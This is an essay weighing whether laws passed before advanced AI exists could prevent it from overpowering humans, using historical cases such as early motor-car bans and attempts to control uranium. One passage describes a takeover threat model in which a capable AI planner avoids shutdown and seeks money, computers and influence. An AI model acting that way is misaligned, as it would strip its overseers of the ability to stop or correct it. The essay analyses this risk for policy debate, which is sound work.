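# Can laws passed before advanced AI exists keep it from overpowering humans? The argument and its historical analogies

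## The argument for legislating before AI becomes dangerous

Early legislation is law that a country adopts before a technology exists, or before the worst harm from it has appeared. Governments have tried it with motor vehicles, weapons and human cloning, and some scientists and politicians now want it for artificial intelligence (AI). They fear advanced AI, which here means AI capable enough to take decisive power from humans if it acted against them. People disagree about how capable an AI would have to be to do this and how soon anyone will build one. Supporters of early law say that once such a system has acted against humans, no parliament will be able to respond. Opponents reply that legislators know too little in advance and can bind too few people. Both sides appeal to history, usually in a sentence or two, without examining the cases.

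### The 2015 panel

On 30 June 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, held a panel titled *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* The speakers included the computer scientists Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, as well as ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson.

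Nextgov's *How Do We Stop Artificial Intelligence from Overpowering Humans?* reports that Russell compared AI with climate change and nuclear weapons, which humans created and now suffer from. It paraphrases him as saying that things could be drastically different today if someone had legislated in the late nineteenth century to curb the use of the internal combustion engine, or in the mid-twentieth to restrict the materials for an atomic bomb. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports the same comparison and adds that Russell spoke of a tipping point after which the damage becomes irreversible, but it doesn't mention the two hypothetical laws. The exact wording of the claim about those laws is therefore weak evidence of what he said. Even in the paraphrase, Russell claims only that things "could" be different, which is much weaker than claiming that they "would" be.

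Veloso replied that even if a few people clearly see the danger in a new technology, sceptics will get in their way. Even if a small group obeyed a policy, she asked, "how do we stop the whole world?" She advised legislators to act against a problem once it occurs. In her example, reported in CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015), people cause accidents by texting while driving, but nobody proposes removing texting from phones. Governments can make rules about texting at the wheel and keep the benefits of texting.

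The texting example works because legislators can still act after each accident and know more than before. Whether that would be true of AI is the point in dispute. The "whole world" question is harder to answer, but it is also an objection to late laws, because a law passed after the harm covers the same territory as one passed before it. Veloso also doubted that the danger was near. FedScoop reported that she told the panel she did not think the integration of abilities such as language and planning was "within the future". That forecast now looks wrong. Winter and Bullock (2026) report in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that by April 2026 engineers at some leading laboratories were saying that AI wrote most of the code for the next generation of AI.

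Atkinson worried instead that too much talk of "doomsday scenarios" could cut off research funding or create a backlash that halts progress, according to ITIF's published account, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* InsideSources reported that he wanted AI research doubled or tripled. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered that even a five percent chance of human extinction would matter enormously. The two men were not really addressing the same question. Atkinson was predicting that early alarm leads to bad restrictions, a political claim that can be checked against past cases as readily as Russell's.

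None of the panellists wanted to stop the research. Russell wanted it to continue as long as it could be halted before it got out of control, and Atkinson agreed that people should forgo a benefit, however large, if the risk is too high, according to another report that CIO carried. The panellists disagreed about when a government should step in, and on what evidence.

### The premises

Russell's remark is an argument by analogy that relies on premises the press did not report. The full argument is roughly as follows.

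1. Someone could build advanced AI.
2. Such a system might pursue goals that differ from those of humans, and humans could not then take power back.
3. People can foresee this danger clearly enough, and early enough, to write a rule against it.
4. A rule is easier to impose at that stage than after the technology has spread.
5. The rule would reach enough of the people and states able to build advanced AI, and they would obey it.
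6. Laws of this kind have prevented great harm from earlier technologies, or would have done so if legislators had passed them.

The argument concludes that legislators should act now. Premises 1 and 2 are forecasts about machines, and studying old statutes will not settle them. Premise 6 is a historical claim, and its second half is a counterfactual about what would have happened under a law that nobody passed. Premises 3, 4 and 5 concern the future, but the only evidence for them is how people and governments have behaved in the past. If the historical record counts against any one of them, Russell's two examples do not help him.

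AI would overpower humans if they could no longer stop or correct what it does, and this could happen without the machine hating anyone. In Russell's version, as CIO reported it, a system takes more information into account than a person can, looks further ahead, and does not have exactly the same goals. A person who tries to stop it is like a weak chess player who wants to take back a game. Being switched off would prevent the system from reaching its goal, so a good enough planner has reason to avoid it, and for the same reason to gain money, computers or influence over people. This differs from the misuse of AI by criminals or armies, where a law can threaten the person responsible. It also need not involve superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks, since a system might need only some of those abilities to take control. Atkinson objected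 that machines would become incredibly intelligent but would lack "intentionality" for a very long time. Russell's argument, however, requires only that a system plan towards a goal, not that it have an inner life. ITIF recorded estimates from the panel that superhuman AI was anywhere from 5 to 150 years away.

### The control dilemma

The best-known reason to doubt early legislation comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. He argued that people could control a technology early in its life, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

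Collingridge's own example was the car, which complicates Russell's argument. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that, on Collingridge's account, it was easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars but impossible to predict air pollution or the dependence on oil. Russell imagines a law passed even earlier, in the 1890s. Chesterman recalls in *When to Regulate AI* that when a British Royal Commission looked into the risks of motor cars in 1906, the chief danger it found was dust. A legislator in the 1890s might therefore have restricted the engine, but probably not because of the climate.

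The same example better supports the other half of the dilemma. Around 1900 electric and petrol cars competed, and petrol won. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) points out that researchers have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, yet a substantial switch back to electric began only recently. Gans also cites a counterexample that Veloso could have used. When governments learned that lead in petrol was harmful, they acted and got a costlier substitute adopted.

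Since prediction fails, Collingridge advised keeping control by choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be, which is the prediction Collingridge had ruled out. The criticism seems to me logically right if people know nothing about how bad the mistakes will be, but they usually know something.

 

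People know something about most technologies, and a law against a catastrophe needs less knowledge than a law that fine-tunes a product. Genus and Stirling make the related point that knowing how similar decisions turned out may be enough to avoid a big mistake. By Collingridge's own test, the worst kind of step is one that nobody could correct afterwards. His advice therefore gives some support to early limits on advanced AI, even though people usually cite his dilemma against them.

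How severe the dilemma is varies a great deal by technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but far from absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists three situations in which regulators have done well:

- The technology was new but the way it did damage was familiar, as with most air pollutants.
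- Precaution was part of the equipment and the routine, as in civil aviation and nuclear power, where a limited number of competent operators run the dangerous machinery.
- The risk came from the research itself and not from later use.

Regulators have struggled with newly identified ways of doing harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. The harm from advanced AI would be of a new kind, and the capability is hard to define. Two other features make regulation easier. Part of the risk arises in research, and if only a few organisations can build the strongest systems, inspectors would have few places to visit. According to the article, regulation that lags and then catches up counts as a success only where the delay doesn't lead to sudden collapse or irreversible change.

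### Acting early against waiting to learn

Economists have tried to work out how much irreversibility should matter. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new one may hide a disaster. If the disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there is one to come. In simplified form, a sector should switch when

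gain per year from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology hides a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which a hidden disaster would strike, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the present value of the old output forgone and the damage suffered from then on. The only reason to delay is that the sector might be unable to switch back. If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one.

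In their numerical example, the probability of a disaster is 20 percent, a hidden disaster takes 20 years on average to strike, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot go back. The yearly chance that a disaster strikes and a sector cannot switch back is then 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half a percent. Even at that low risk, the best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because the damage grows along with it.

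The 40 and 60 years are rough estimates, because a modest change in the discount rate would move them a lot. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, barely more than the faster growth rate, so distant losses hardly shrink. With the example's values, a sector with the highest damages that gets stuck at the start loses about 336 times its annual output in the slower case and 2,050 times in the faster one. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are.

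A more basic objection concerns how society learns. In their model, knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) assumes instead that harms show up only in use, so society learns nothing about them by waiting. The model has two periods, and a small example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. The technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period of use. There is a 30 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does harm of 40 in each period of use. Full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. The example ignores discounting.

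Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2. If adoption is reversible, society drops a harmful technology and keeps a harmless one, so the second period is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the total is +5. If adoption is irreversible, society cannot drop a harmful technology and takes a net loss of 30, so the second period is worth 7 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 and the total is −4. Never adopting gives 0. If a laboratory could find out during the first period whether the technology is harmful, without anyone using it, waiting would be best, at 0.7 × 10 = +7.

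| Policy | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully at once | +5 | −4 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one period while a laboratory finds the answer | +7 | +7 |

The columns differ only in whether society can go back. With these numbers, adopting at once is better than never adopting only if the chance of getting stuck is below five in nine. The bottom row depends entirely on what the laboratory finds. If it finds nothing, waiting amounts to never adopting.

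Learning from use works poorly against the danger Russell described, because an event that reveals humans have lost control leaves no second period in which to apply the lesson. People can still learn from smaller failures, provided these come first and resemble the large one. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, also by Gans, concludes that making firms liable after harm often works better than prohibiting things in advance. This conclusion has the same problem, because liability requires a court that can still collect damages.

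Later work considers more than a simple choice between acting and waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both kinds of learning at once and arrives at a cap on how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Of the policies considered, this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, and in the main version of the model it is the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), pausing AI development for safety research later rather than earlier is better only if stronger models make that research more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date. Otherwise an early pause is better because it protects more of the development that follows.

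These arguments help answer Veloso's advice to wait for the problem, but they don't address her question about the whole world. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an ideal planner directs every sector. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's, the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, so nobody exceeds it. A real law faces holdouts, countries or groups that stay outside an agreement and can still build what it forbids. Chesterman notes that when the United States restricted stem cell research in 2001, American researchers fell behind those abroad. If the danger from AI crosses borders, a law with that effect would change who builds the dangerous system but might do little to reduce the danger.

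Given this uncertainty, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should now build up the expertise, information and legal powers to regulate AI later. They think rigid, detailed rules for nuclear weapons would likely have been foolish if written before anyone was developing the weapons. This nearly contradicts Russell's bomb example, but a limit on uranium is much simpler than a detailed code for weapons that do not exist. They also reject Veloso's timing, because institutions take years to build and a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

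### What a law would have to change

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a blunter objection in December 2017. In *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*, he wrote that a law on AI research is pointless unless it changes at least one person's behaviour. He asked those who wanted such laws to say who would have to do what differently, and how that would make the world safer from AI. He had not yet seen anyone propose an explicit rule. Brooks also thought the AI of the day was not particularly powerful. That judgement no longer holds, but his demand for specifics does not depend on it.

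Russell's two examples only partly meet this standard. "Restrict the materials" at least points to mines, refineries and the governments that own them. "Curb the use of the engine" leaves open whether the law would bind manufacturers, drivers or oil companies, and what they would have used instead. A 2023 open letter, which Gans quotes, came closer by specifying who should act and what they should do. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It is less clear how the pause would make anyone safer, beyond the hope that experts would use the time to agree on safety protocols.

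Brooks also argued that a government that dislikes killer drone swarms should ban what they do rather than the technique behind them, since engineers can build such a swarm without anything they would call AI. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas similarly argues, according to a review of his book, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), that rules for advanced AI should address capabilities, because bans on techniques catch harmless uses or fail to match any identifiable harm. However, capabilities are harder to inspect than machines or uranium, which can be counted or weighed, because a capability may not be detectable until someone has built the system.

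These objections, together with the premises, give five questions to put to each historical case.

1. Did anyone foresee the harm? It matters whether legislators had the eventual harm in mind or, like the commissioners worried about dust, a different one. A law can also do good by accident, but that is no evidence of foresight.
2. What could the law control? Some technologies depend on a scarce material or a large plant. Others need only knowledge, which is much harder to confine.
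3. Whom did the law reach? This is Veloso's question, and the answer has to include the holdouts and what they were able to build.
4. Who complied? Signing is not compliance, which means actually obeying the rule. Here one has to look at verification, the means by which others could check, and at enforcement, the penalties or force they could apply to those who cheated.
5. What would have differed without the law? A ban on something nobody wanted to build will have a perfect record and prove very little. The useful evidence is a country that wanted the technology, could have had it, and held back because of the rule.

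## Early laws against the motor car

Several governments restricted motor vehicles while the internal combustion engine was new, although Russell's example presupposes that nobody did. One Swiss canton kept almost all motor vehicles off its roads for 25 years. None of these governments was trying to protect the climate, but their laws still help test Russell's claim because they show what an early restriction on the car could achieve and how long it could last.

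### Britain's rules for road locomotives

The British Parliament passed the Locomotive Act in 1865 to regulate steam traction engines, heavy machines that hauled loads along ordinary roads. The Act limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required at least three people to attend each vehicle. One of them had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag by day and a red lamp by night, according to Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023). Parliament's reasons for being so strict are less clear. Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic* attributes the rules to a wish to protect the railways from steam coaches, while The Independent (2015) also mentions lobbying by operators of horse-drawn carriages. When the first petrol car on British roads, a Benz three-wheeler, arrived in 1888, it was subject to these rules written for steam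 engines.

In 1878 Parliament removed the flag from the statute for England, requiring only that the person on foot keep 20 yards ahead and help with any horses that met the engine. Local authorities could still insist on a flag, but the law set no minimum size. Worcester People and Places recounts that Henry Hewetson, Benz's agent in England, enraged the police by sending his young son ahead with an inch of red ribbon on a pencil. Even Henry Chaplin, the responsible minister, still listed the red flag among the law's requirements when he asked the Commons to relax it in June 1896, according to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates.

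The police did enforce the other rules. In January 1896 a constable in Kent saw William Arnold drive past in an imported Benz at about 8 miles an hour, with nobody walking in front, and caught him after a half-hour chase. The fines came to a few shillings, but with costs Arnold paid more than £4 (Motor Sport, *Red Flag*, 2014). A car on a public road is hard to hide, and there were still few enough cars for a village policeman to enforce the rules.

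Chaplin's main argument for change was foreign competition. He said that England was "greatly behind other countries" and that foreigners held the chief patents. Members with concerns about his bill spoke of damage to roads and bridges, which local ratepayers would have to repair, and of the future of horse breeding. Nobody in the debate treated the exhaust as worse than a visible nuisance.

The resulting statute, the UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, exempted vehicles under three tons from the old rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour. They had to carry a bell, and a lamp at night, and be built to give off no "smoke or visible vapour". According to Hansard's *Exemption of light locomotives*, the reason for the vapour rule was that vapour might annoy people. A petrol car could fully meet this standard because carbon dioxide is invisible, but a steam car had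 more trouble meeting it.

The weight limit nearly had a larger effect on the choice of engine. An earlier version of the bill set it at two tons, and the minister who presented that version to the Lords admitted to "legislating somewhat in the dark", since Britain had no experience of such vehicles. According to Hansard, he had heard that two tons would exclude electric omnibuses entirely. Parliament settled on three tons and did not count the weight of batteries. Otherwise, a law meant to protect road surfaces would have held back electric buses. The former minister Anthony Mundella wanted to keep speeds and wheel widths out of the statute altogether, so that officials could adjust them as the invention developed. Collingridge gave much the same advice in 1980.

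### Graubünden's ban

The canton of Graubünden, in the Alps of eastern Switzerland, went much further. On 17 August 1900 its government banned cars from every road in the canton. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Urteil vom 1. Oktober 1920* (1920), a judgment on the ban's legality, quotes the government's reason, which was that cars had endangered mail coaches and other carriages and that more such incidents could end in catastrophe. Landwehr's *Graubünden* dates the ban to 24 August, but 17 August is almost certainly right, because the court had the decision in front of it and the Institut für Kulturforschung Graubünden's *GR 2025* gives the same date.

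Cars were a real danger because the mountain roads were narrow and horses bolted at the sight of them. Money and resentment mattered too. Local communities paid for most of the road upkeep, and the first motorists were rich visitors who covered the locals in dust. The historian Simon Bundi, interviewed in Steiner's *Graubünden's hairpin turn from car-free to four-wheel drive* (2025), adds that the canton had few taxpayers for its long road network and had just spent heavily on a railway. A leaflet reprinted in Rosenfluh's *Als die Autos skifahren lernten* (2018) asked whether the roads were for the people of Graubünden or for "foreign motorists".

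At first the government granted a few revocable permits. In 1906 the cantonal parliament tried to open certain roads to cars for a fee of 50 francs, but the all-male electorate voted it down. The main popular votes were as follows.

| Date | What the voters decided |
|---|---|
| 13 October 1907 | Rejected the plan to open certain roads |
| 5 March 1911 | Wrote a total ban into law and forbade the government to grant permits |
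| 21 March 1920 | Rejected limited admission of cars by 14,644 votes to 6,754 |
| 13 March 1921 | Allowed cars for medical purposes, fire brigades and certain occupations |
| 24 June 1923 | Opened some roads on trial, until the end of 1924 |
| 21 June 1925 | Lifted the ban, with 52 percent in favour |

Writers disagree about how many votes there were. Swissinfo's *The Swiss canton where cars had to be pulled by horses* and Swiss Spectator's *Graubünden Car Free 1900-1925* count ten. Landwehr also counts ten, made up of nine cantonal votes and one federal vote on the constitutional article about cars, which probably explains why some accounts say nine. Zwischengas' *Das Jahrhundert des Automobils* gives seven because it counts popular initiatives. Ten is the best total if it includes the federal vote. Swissinfo is wrong that the voters refused every relaxation until 1925. They agreed to the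 exceptions of 1921, and Zwischengas reproduces a cantonal notice that confirms the trial opening of 1923. When the trial expired, the total ban of 1911 came back into force.

The ban had exceptions that the canton could not remove. Federal rules exempted army vehicles. During the First World War, when horses and food were short, the federal government used its emergency powers to let the canton license lorries for essential supplies, and later vehicles for medical use. The canton issued permits for 22 vehicles. From 1919 the federal post office ran buses there despite the ban.

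In May 1920, after the canton had cancelled the wartime permits, L. Kofmel of Chur and several others asked the Federal Supreme Court to strike down the ban. They argued that no other canton or civilised state still banned cars completely. They said that cars could use the mountain roads, as army and post vehicles had done, and that speed limits and Sunday restrictions would deal with the dust and the danger. They concluded that a total ban was arbitrary and violated their freedom to trade and to move about.

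The court rejected the complaint on 1 October 1920. It required the canton only to point to serious public interests, rather than a whim or a dislike of novelty, and not to show that the ban was necessary. It found that dust, fumes and danger to other road users qualified, and it left the canton to weigh those harms against the benefits of cars. The judges also doubted that the general right to use a public road covered a machine so unlike earlier vehicles. So a ban could survive in court even when everyone else had accepted the technology, as long as the harm was real and the voters wanted it banned.

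Drivers seem to have mostly obeyed the rule. At the cantonal border, they switched off their engines and hired horses or oxen to pull their cars. Karl August Lingner, a mouthwash manufacturer who owned a castle in the Lower Engadine, had his limousine towed from the border so that he could drive it on his own grounds. Compliance was easy to check because moving cars were loud and few roads led into the canton.

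Support for the ban weakened as post buses gave people their first ride in a motor vehicle, doctors sought to reach remote patients faster, and resorts that had once advertised their quiet began to fear losing guests to places that admitted cars. The 1925 vote was still close. Some suspected the government of choosing a date in June because many farmers, who tended to oppose cars, would be in the high pastures and unable to vote.

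At the end of 1925 the canton had 136 passenger cars. Swissinfo reports that the number of vehicles grew tenfold within six years, and Swiss Spectator puts the number of cars in 1967 at 24,000. Today the canton has about 126,000 cars for some 200,000 inhabitants, and Steiner reports that it has more cars per person than Switzerland as a whole. Twenty-five years without cars thus left no lasting habit of doing without them. The ban controlled who drove on the canton's roads, but engineers elsewhere kept improving the car and building the industry around it, so a finished product was available when the voters changed their minds.

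### Prince Edward Island's ban

The Canadian province of Prince Edward Island banned cars in 1908, when it had only seven of them. Islanders feared for their safety, their horses and livestock, and their poor roads. In 1913 the legislature voted to allow driving on three days a week. The public outcry led the government to hold a plebiscite at school district meetings, in which an estimated 90 percent supported the ban.

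The government suppressed the official results and let individual districts petition to admit cars, which left some roads open and others closed. A motorist who wanted to cross a closed district had to have the car hauled by horse or carried by rail. More districts admitted cars each year, and in 1919 the province lifted what remained of the ban. It had lasted only eleven years, even though an island with seven cars is about as favourable a place for early legislation as one could find. Hardly anyone had anything to lose, and outsiders could not simply drive in.

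### What legislators feared, and what scientists knew

The British Royal Commission on Motor Cars reported in July 1906, after Parliament had raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour. According to The Spectator (1906), the Commission recommended abolishing this general limit, setting a limit of 12 miles an hour in towns and villages, and raising taxes on cars to pay for better roads. Its concern with dust, which Chesterman mentions, was more reasonable than it now sounds. A market gardener at Brentford testified that dust from cars destroyed the value of his produce, and the commissioners concluded that a car raised little dust below 10 miles an hour and far more between 12 and 20. In Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts*, even an official of the Automobile Club named dust as the chief cause of hostility to the car.

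A Lords debate in July 1908 shows how quickly cars had become harder to control (Hansard, 1908). Lord Willoughby, who had voted for the 20-mile-an-hour limit, said the police had found it impossible to enforce on the open road. He complained that "society" had set out to thwart them and that motorists had every social and financial influence behind them. Another peer estimated that Britain by then had about 60,000 cars and 40,000 motorcycles. Twelve years earlier, a single constable could catch an offender and get a conviction. This is good evidence for the premise that a rule is easier to impose before a technology spreads.

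Some members of Parliament wanted manufacturers to limit the speed of the car itself, an idea the Commission had examined and rejected. John Burns, the minister in charge, agreed with the Commission. He told the Commons that, as an engineer, he knew "how governors can be tampered with" (governors are devices that cap an engine's speed), according to Hansard (1908). The measure that came closest to discouraging petrol use was a duty of threepence a gallon. David Lloyd George introduced it in his 1909 budget, along with licence fees that rose with horsepower, as Commercial Motor's *Royal conclusions* recounts. He wanted the money for road repairs.

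Scientists already knew something about warming when Parliament relaxed the Locomotive Acts in August 1896. That April, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had published a calculation that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth's surface by about 5 to 6 °C, roughly twice today's central estimate. He was mainly trying to explain the ice ages. He expected a large increase in carbon dioxide to take thousands of years at the rate coal was then being burned, and he later welcomed the prospect of a milder climate.

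A well-read legislator in 1896 could therefore have known the basic mechanism, but not that it was dangerous. Nobody could have known how fast fuel use would grow, and the man who understood the effect best thought it would do good. A legislator alarmed by the calculation would have tried to restrict coal, which then supplied nearly all the fossil carbon, and might have seen petrol as part of the remedy.

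### What a ban on the engine would have done to the climate

Chesterman notes that transport produces about a quarter of today's energy-related carbon dioxide. But warming depends on total emissions over time, and for much of the industrial era coal contributed far more than oil. Since 1850 people have emitted about 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by burning fossil fuels and making cement. Oil accounts for about 35 percent of that, and road vehicles have burned perhaps 40 percent of the oil.

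1,800 × 0.35 × 0.40 ≈ 250 billion tonnes

This is about 14 percent of the fossil total, and about 10 percent of all human emissions if forest clearing is included. The central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, is 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. On that basis, the carbon dioxide from every car, lorry and motorcycle ever driven has warmed the planet by about 0.11 °C, out of a total of somewhat more than 1.3 °C. The 40 percent figure is the least certain input. If it were 50 percent, the warming would be 0.14 °C.

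The internal combustion engine also powers ships, tractors and aircraft, so a law against the engine itself would have affected more than road vehicles. But even if people had never burned any oil and had not replaced it with anything, the same method estimates that this would have avoided less than 0.3 °C of warming.

People would have replaced the petrol car with something else, which makes the counterfactual difficult. The United States census of 1900 counted 4,192 cars built by American manufacturers. Of these, 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol, or 40, 38 and 22 percent. It would have been a very good time for a government to steer the industry away from petrol. But steam cars also burned fuel, and generally more of it per mile. Railways ran on coal. Electric cars had no exhaust, but most of the power stations that charged them burned fuel.

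An electric car's emissions relative to a petrol car's would have depended mainly on the power station's efficiency, meaning the share of the coal's heat that it turned into electricity. If the electric car uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre, and coal gives off 0.34 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat, the car's emissions per kilometre are 0.068 kilograms divided by the station's efficiency. A petrol car that burns 10 litres per 100 kilometres emits about 0.23 kilograms per kilometre.

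| Efficiency of the coal power station | Electric car, kg of CO₂ per km | Compared with the petrol car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1.36 | about six times as much |
| 10 percent | 0.68 | about three times as much |
| 20 percent | 0.34 | about one and a half times as much |
| 30 percent | 0.23 | the same |
| 40 percent | 0.17 | about a quarter less |

Power stations around 1900 were near the top of the table, and coal plants did not commonly reach 30 percent efficiency until about the 1950s. Switching from petrol to coal-fired electricity in the first half of the century would therefore have made the climate slightly worse. Those decades add little to the total because most driving has happened since. After 1950, an electric fleet would have cut emissions modestly where its power came from coal, and nearly eliminated them where it came from dams or nuclear plants. If electric cars had halved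 road transport emissions overall, the world would now be about 0.05 °C cooler.

This estimate could be too low. A century of investment might have produced good batteries decades sooner, which would have helped with much more than cars. Cheap petrol cars also spread cities out and led people to make extra journeys, while slower, more expensive transport might have kept them living closer together. Nobody can reliably estimate the size of either effect. Russell may also have been thinking of harms besides rising temperatures, such as smog or wars over oil.

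Even the small saving assumes that the law applied everywhere. In the 1890s German, French and American firms were all building cars, and a British ban would not have bound them. Chaplin's complaint about foreign patents shows how a parliament reacts when foreign firms are free of its restrictions. Graubünden could protect its villages with its own ban because the harm it cared about was dust from cars on its own roads. Carbon dioxide from a car in Detroit warms Graubünden as much as carbon dioxide from a car in Chur, the canton's capital. Veloso's question about the whole world is therefore a fatal objection to a national climate law of the 1890s, though not to a national law against dust.

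Russell's claim that things could be "drastically different" does not hold for the climate if the law he had in mind restricted only the engine. The claim would be far stronger for a worldwide limit on burning coal and oil, because their carbon does the damage whichever machine burns them. This is Brooks's point about banning a harm rather than a technique. But such a limit would have been a much bigger task in 1896, because it would have had to restrict the fuel that every industrial economy ran on.

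### The red flag as a warning against regulation

Writers on technology more often use the early car laws to make the opposite point, that frightened legislators hold back useful inventions. Their usual example is the man with the red flag. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, applies the example to artificial intelligence. It argues that regulators met an unfamiliar machine, the car, with precautions against a familiar danger, the runaway horse. In its account, these precautions delayed the benefits of faster travel and gave the public a false sense of security, since people who relied on the flag had no need to learn how to behave around fast traffic. AEI suspects that AI rules in Europe and the United States repeat the mistake, because they rely on tools for managing risks that regulators already understand.

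Traffic in Towns says that the 1865 Act kept the car from taking root in Britain "for a few years". The first Benz appeared on British roads eight years before the Act of 1896, and by 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles. A writer quoted in The Independent thought that the 1865 Act stopped British innovation in powered road transport for more than a quarter of a century. That may be fair for steam carriages, but it cannot be true of petrol cars, which did not exist for most of that time.

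The law was only part of the reason for those few years of delay. Britain had cheap coal and excellent steam engines, so its engineers had less reason to work on petrol, and its large engineering firms mostly stayed out of the early motor trade. The first British group set up to make cars registered in November 1895, before the law changed, although its founders may well have expected the change. The old Acts probably delayed the car in Britain by years rather than decades, and they did not delay it in France or Germany.

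The fear behind the flag was reasonable. Using newspaper reports, Lord Willoughby counted 215 people killed in motor accidents in 1907, and road crashes now kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Legislators correctly foresaw the danger of speed, but their remedy was bad because it removed the car's main advantage along with the risk. Driving tests, better roads and seat belts reduced the danger with far fewer drawbacks, and governments introduced them after people had died, as Veloso's advice would suggest.

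AEI ends its article by conceding that carbon emissions, which the early regulators never considered, now look like the car's existential risk. The concession supports its argument that precautions follow known dangers, but not the conclusion that regulators should have done less, since leaving the car alone did nothing about emissions. Nobody warned the British and Swiss legislators about the climate, whereas legislators considering advanced AI have been explicitly warned of the harm in question, by Russell among others, and have to decide whether to believe the warnings.

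## Attempts to control the materials for atomic bombs, 1939 to 1949

Russell's second example was a mid-century law to restrict the materials for an atomic bomb. As with the car, governments did more than the example implies. Physicists tried to keep the science of fission secret. The United States and Britain then tried to buy up the world's uranium. Congress made bomb material in America a government monopoly, and the US government proposed international control of it worldwide. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

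### Why a bomb needs scarce material

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and about two and a half neutrons on average. If two of those neutrons each split another nucleus, the number of splitting nuclei doubles at every step. About 80 doublings are enough to split half a kilogram of uranium, and they take less than a millionth of a second.

Natural uranium cannot explode in this way because only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons without keeping the reaction going. One solution is enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent, so even a perfect enrichment plant would have needed

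64 × 0.80 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 7,300 kilograms

of natural uranium. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the actual requirement at about 10 tonnes per bomb. The two kinds of uranium are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by a tiny difference in weight. The complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where they did this, took 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme.

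The other solution is plutonium. In a nuclear reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which chemists can separate from the uranium. The reactor also needs a moderator, such as very pure graphite or heavy water, to slow the neutrons. A graphite reactor of the time took about 50 tonnes of uranium, and the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes in all. Plutonium was cheaper to obtain than enriched uranium but much harder to make into a bomb, because precisely shaped explosives had to squeeze it from all sides at once.

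Both routes require tonnes of uranium and huge factories. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. A spy can steal drawings from a laboratory, but not an enrichment plant. According to CERN Courier, Leo Szilard, James Franck and other Manhattan Project scientists warned officials that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret, and that many countries could build one if they had fissile material. This is the argument for controlling the material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that some people now make a similar argument for controlling advanced AI chips.

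### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had first tried to control the knowledge. He thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, patented it in 1934 and got the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Szilard expected people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Collingridge described the same dilemma 45 years later.

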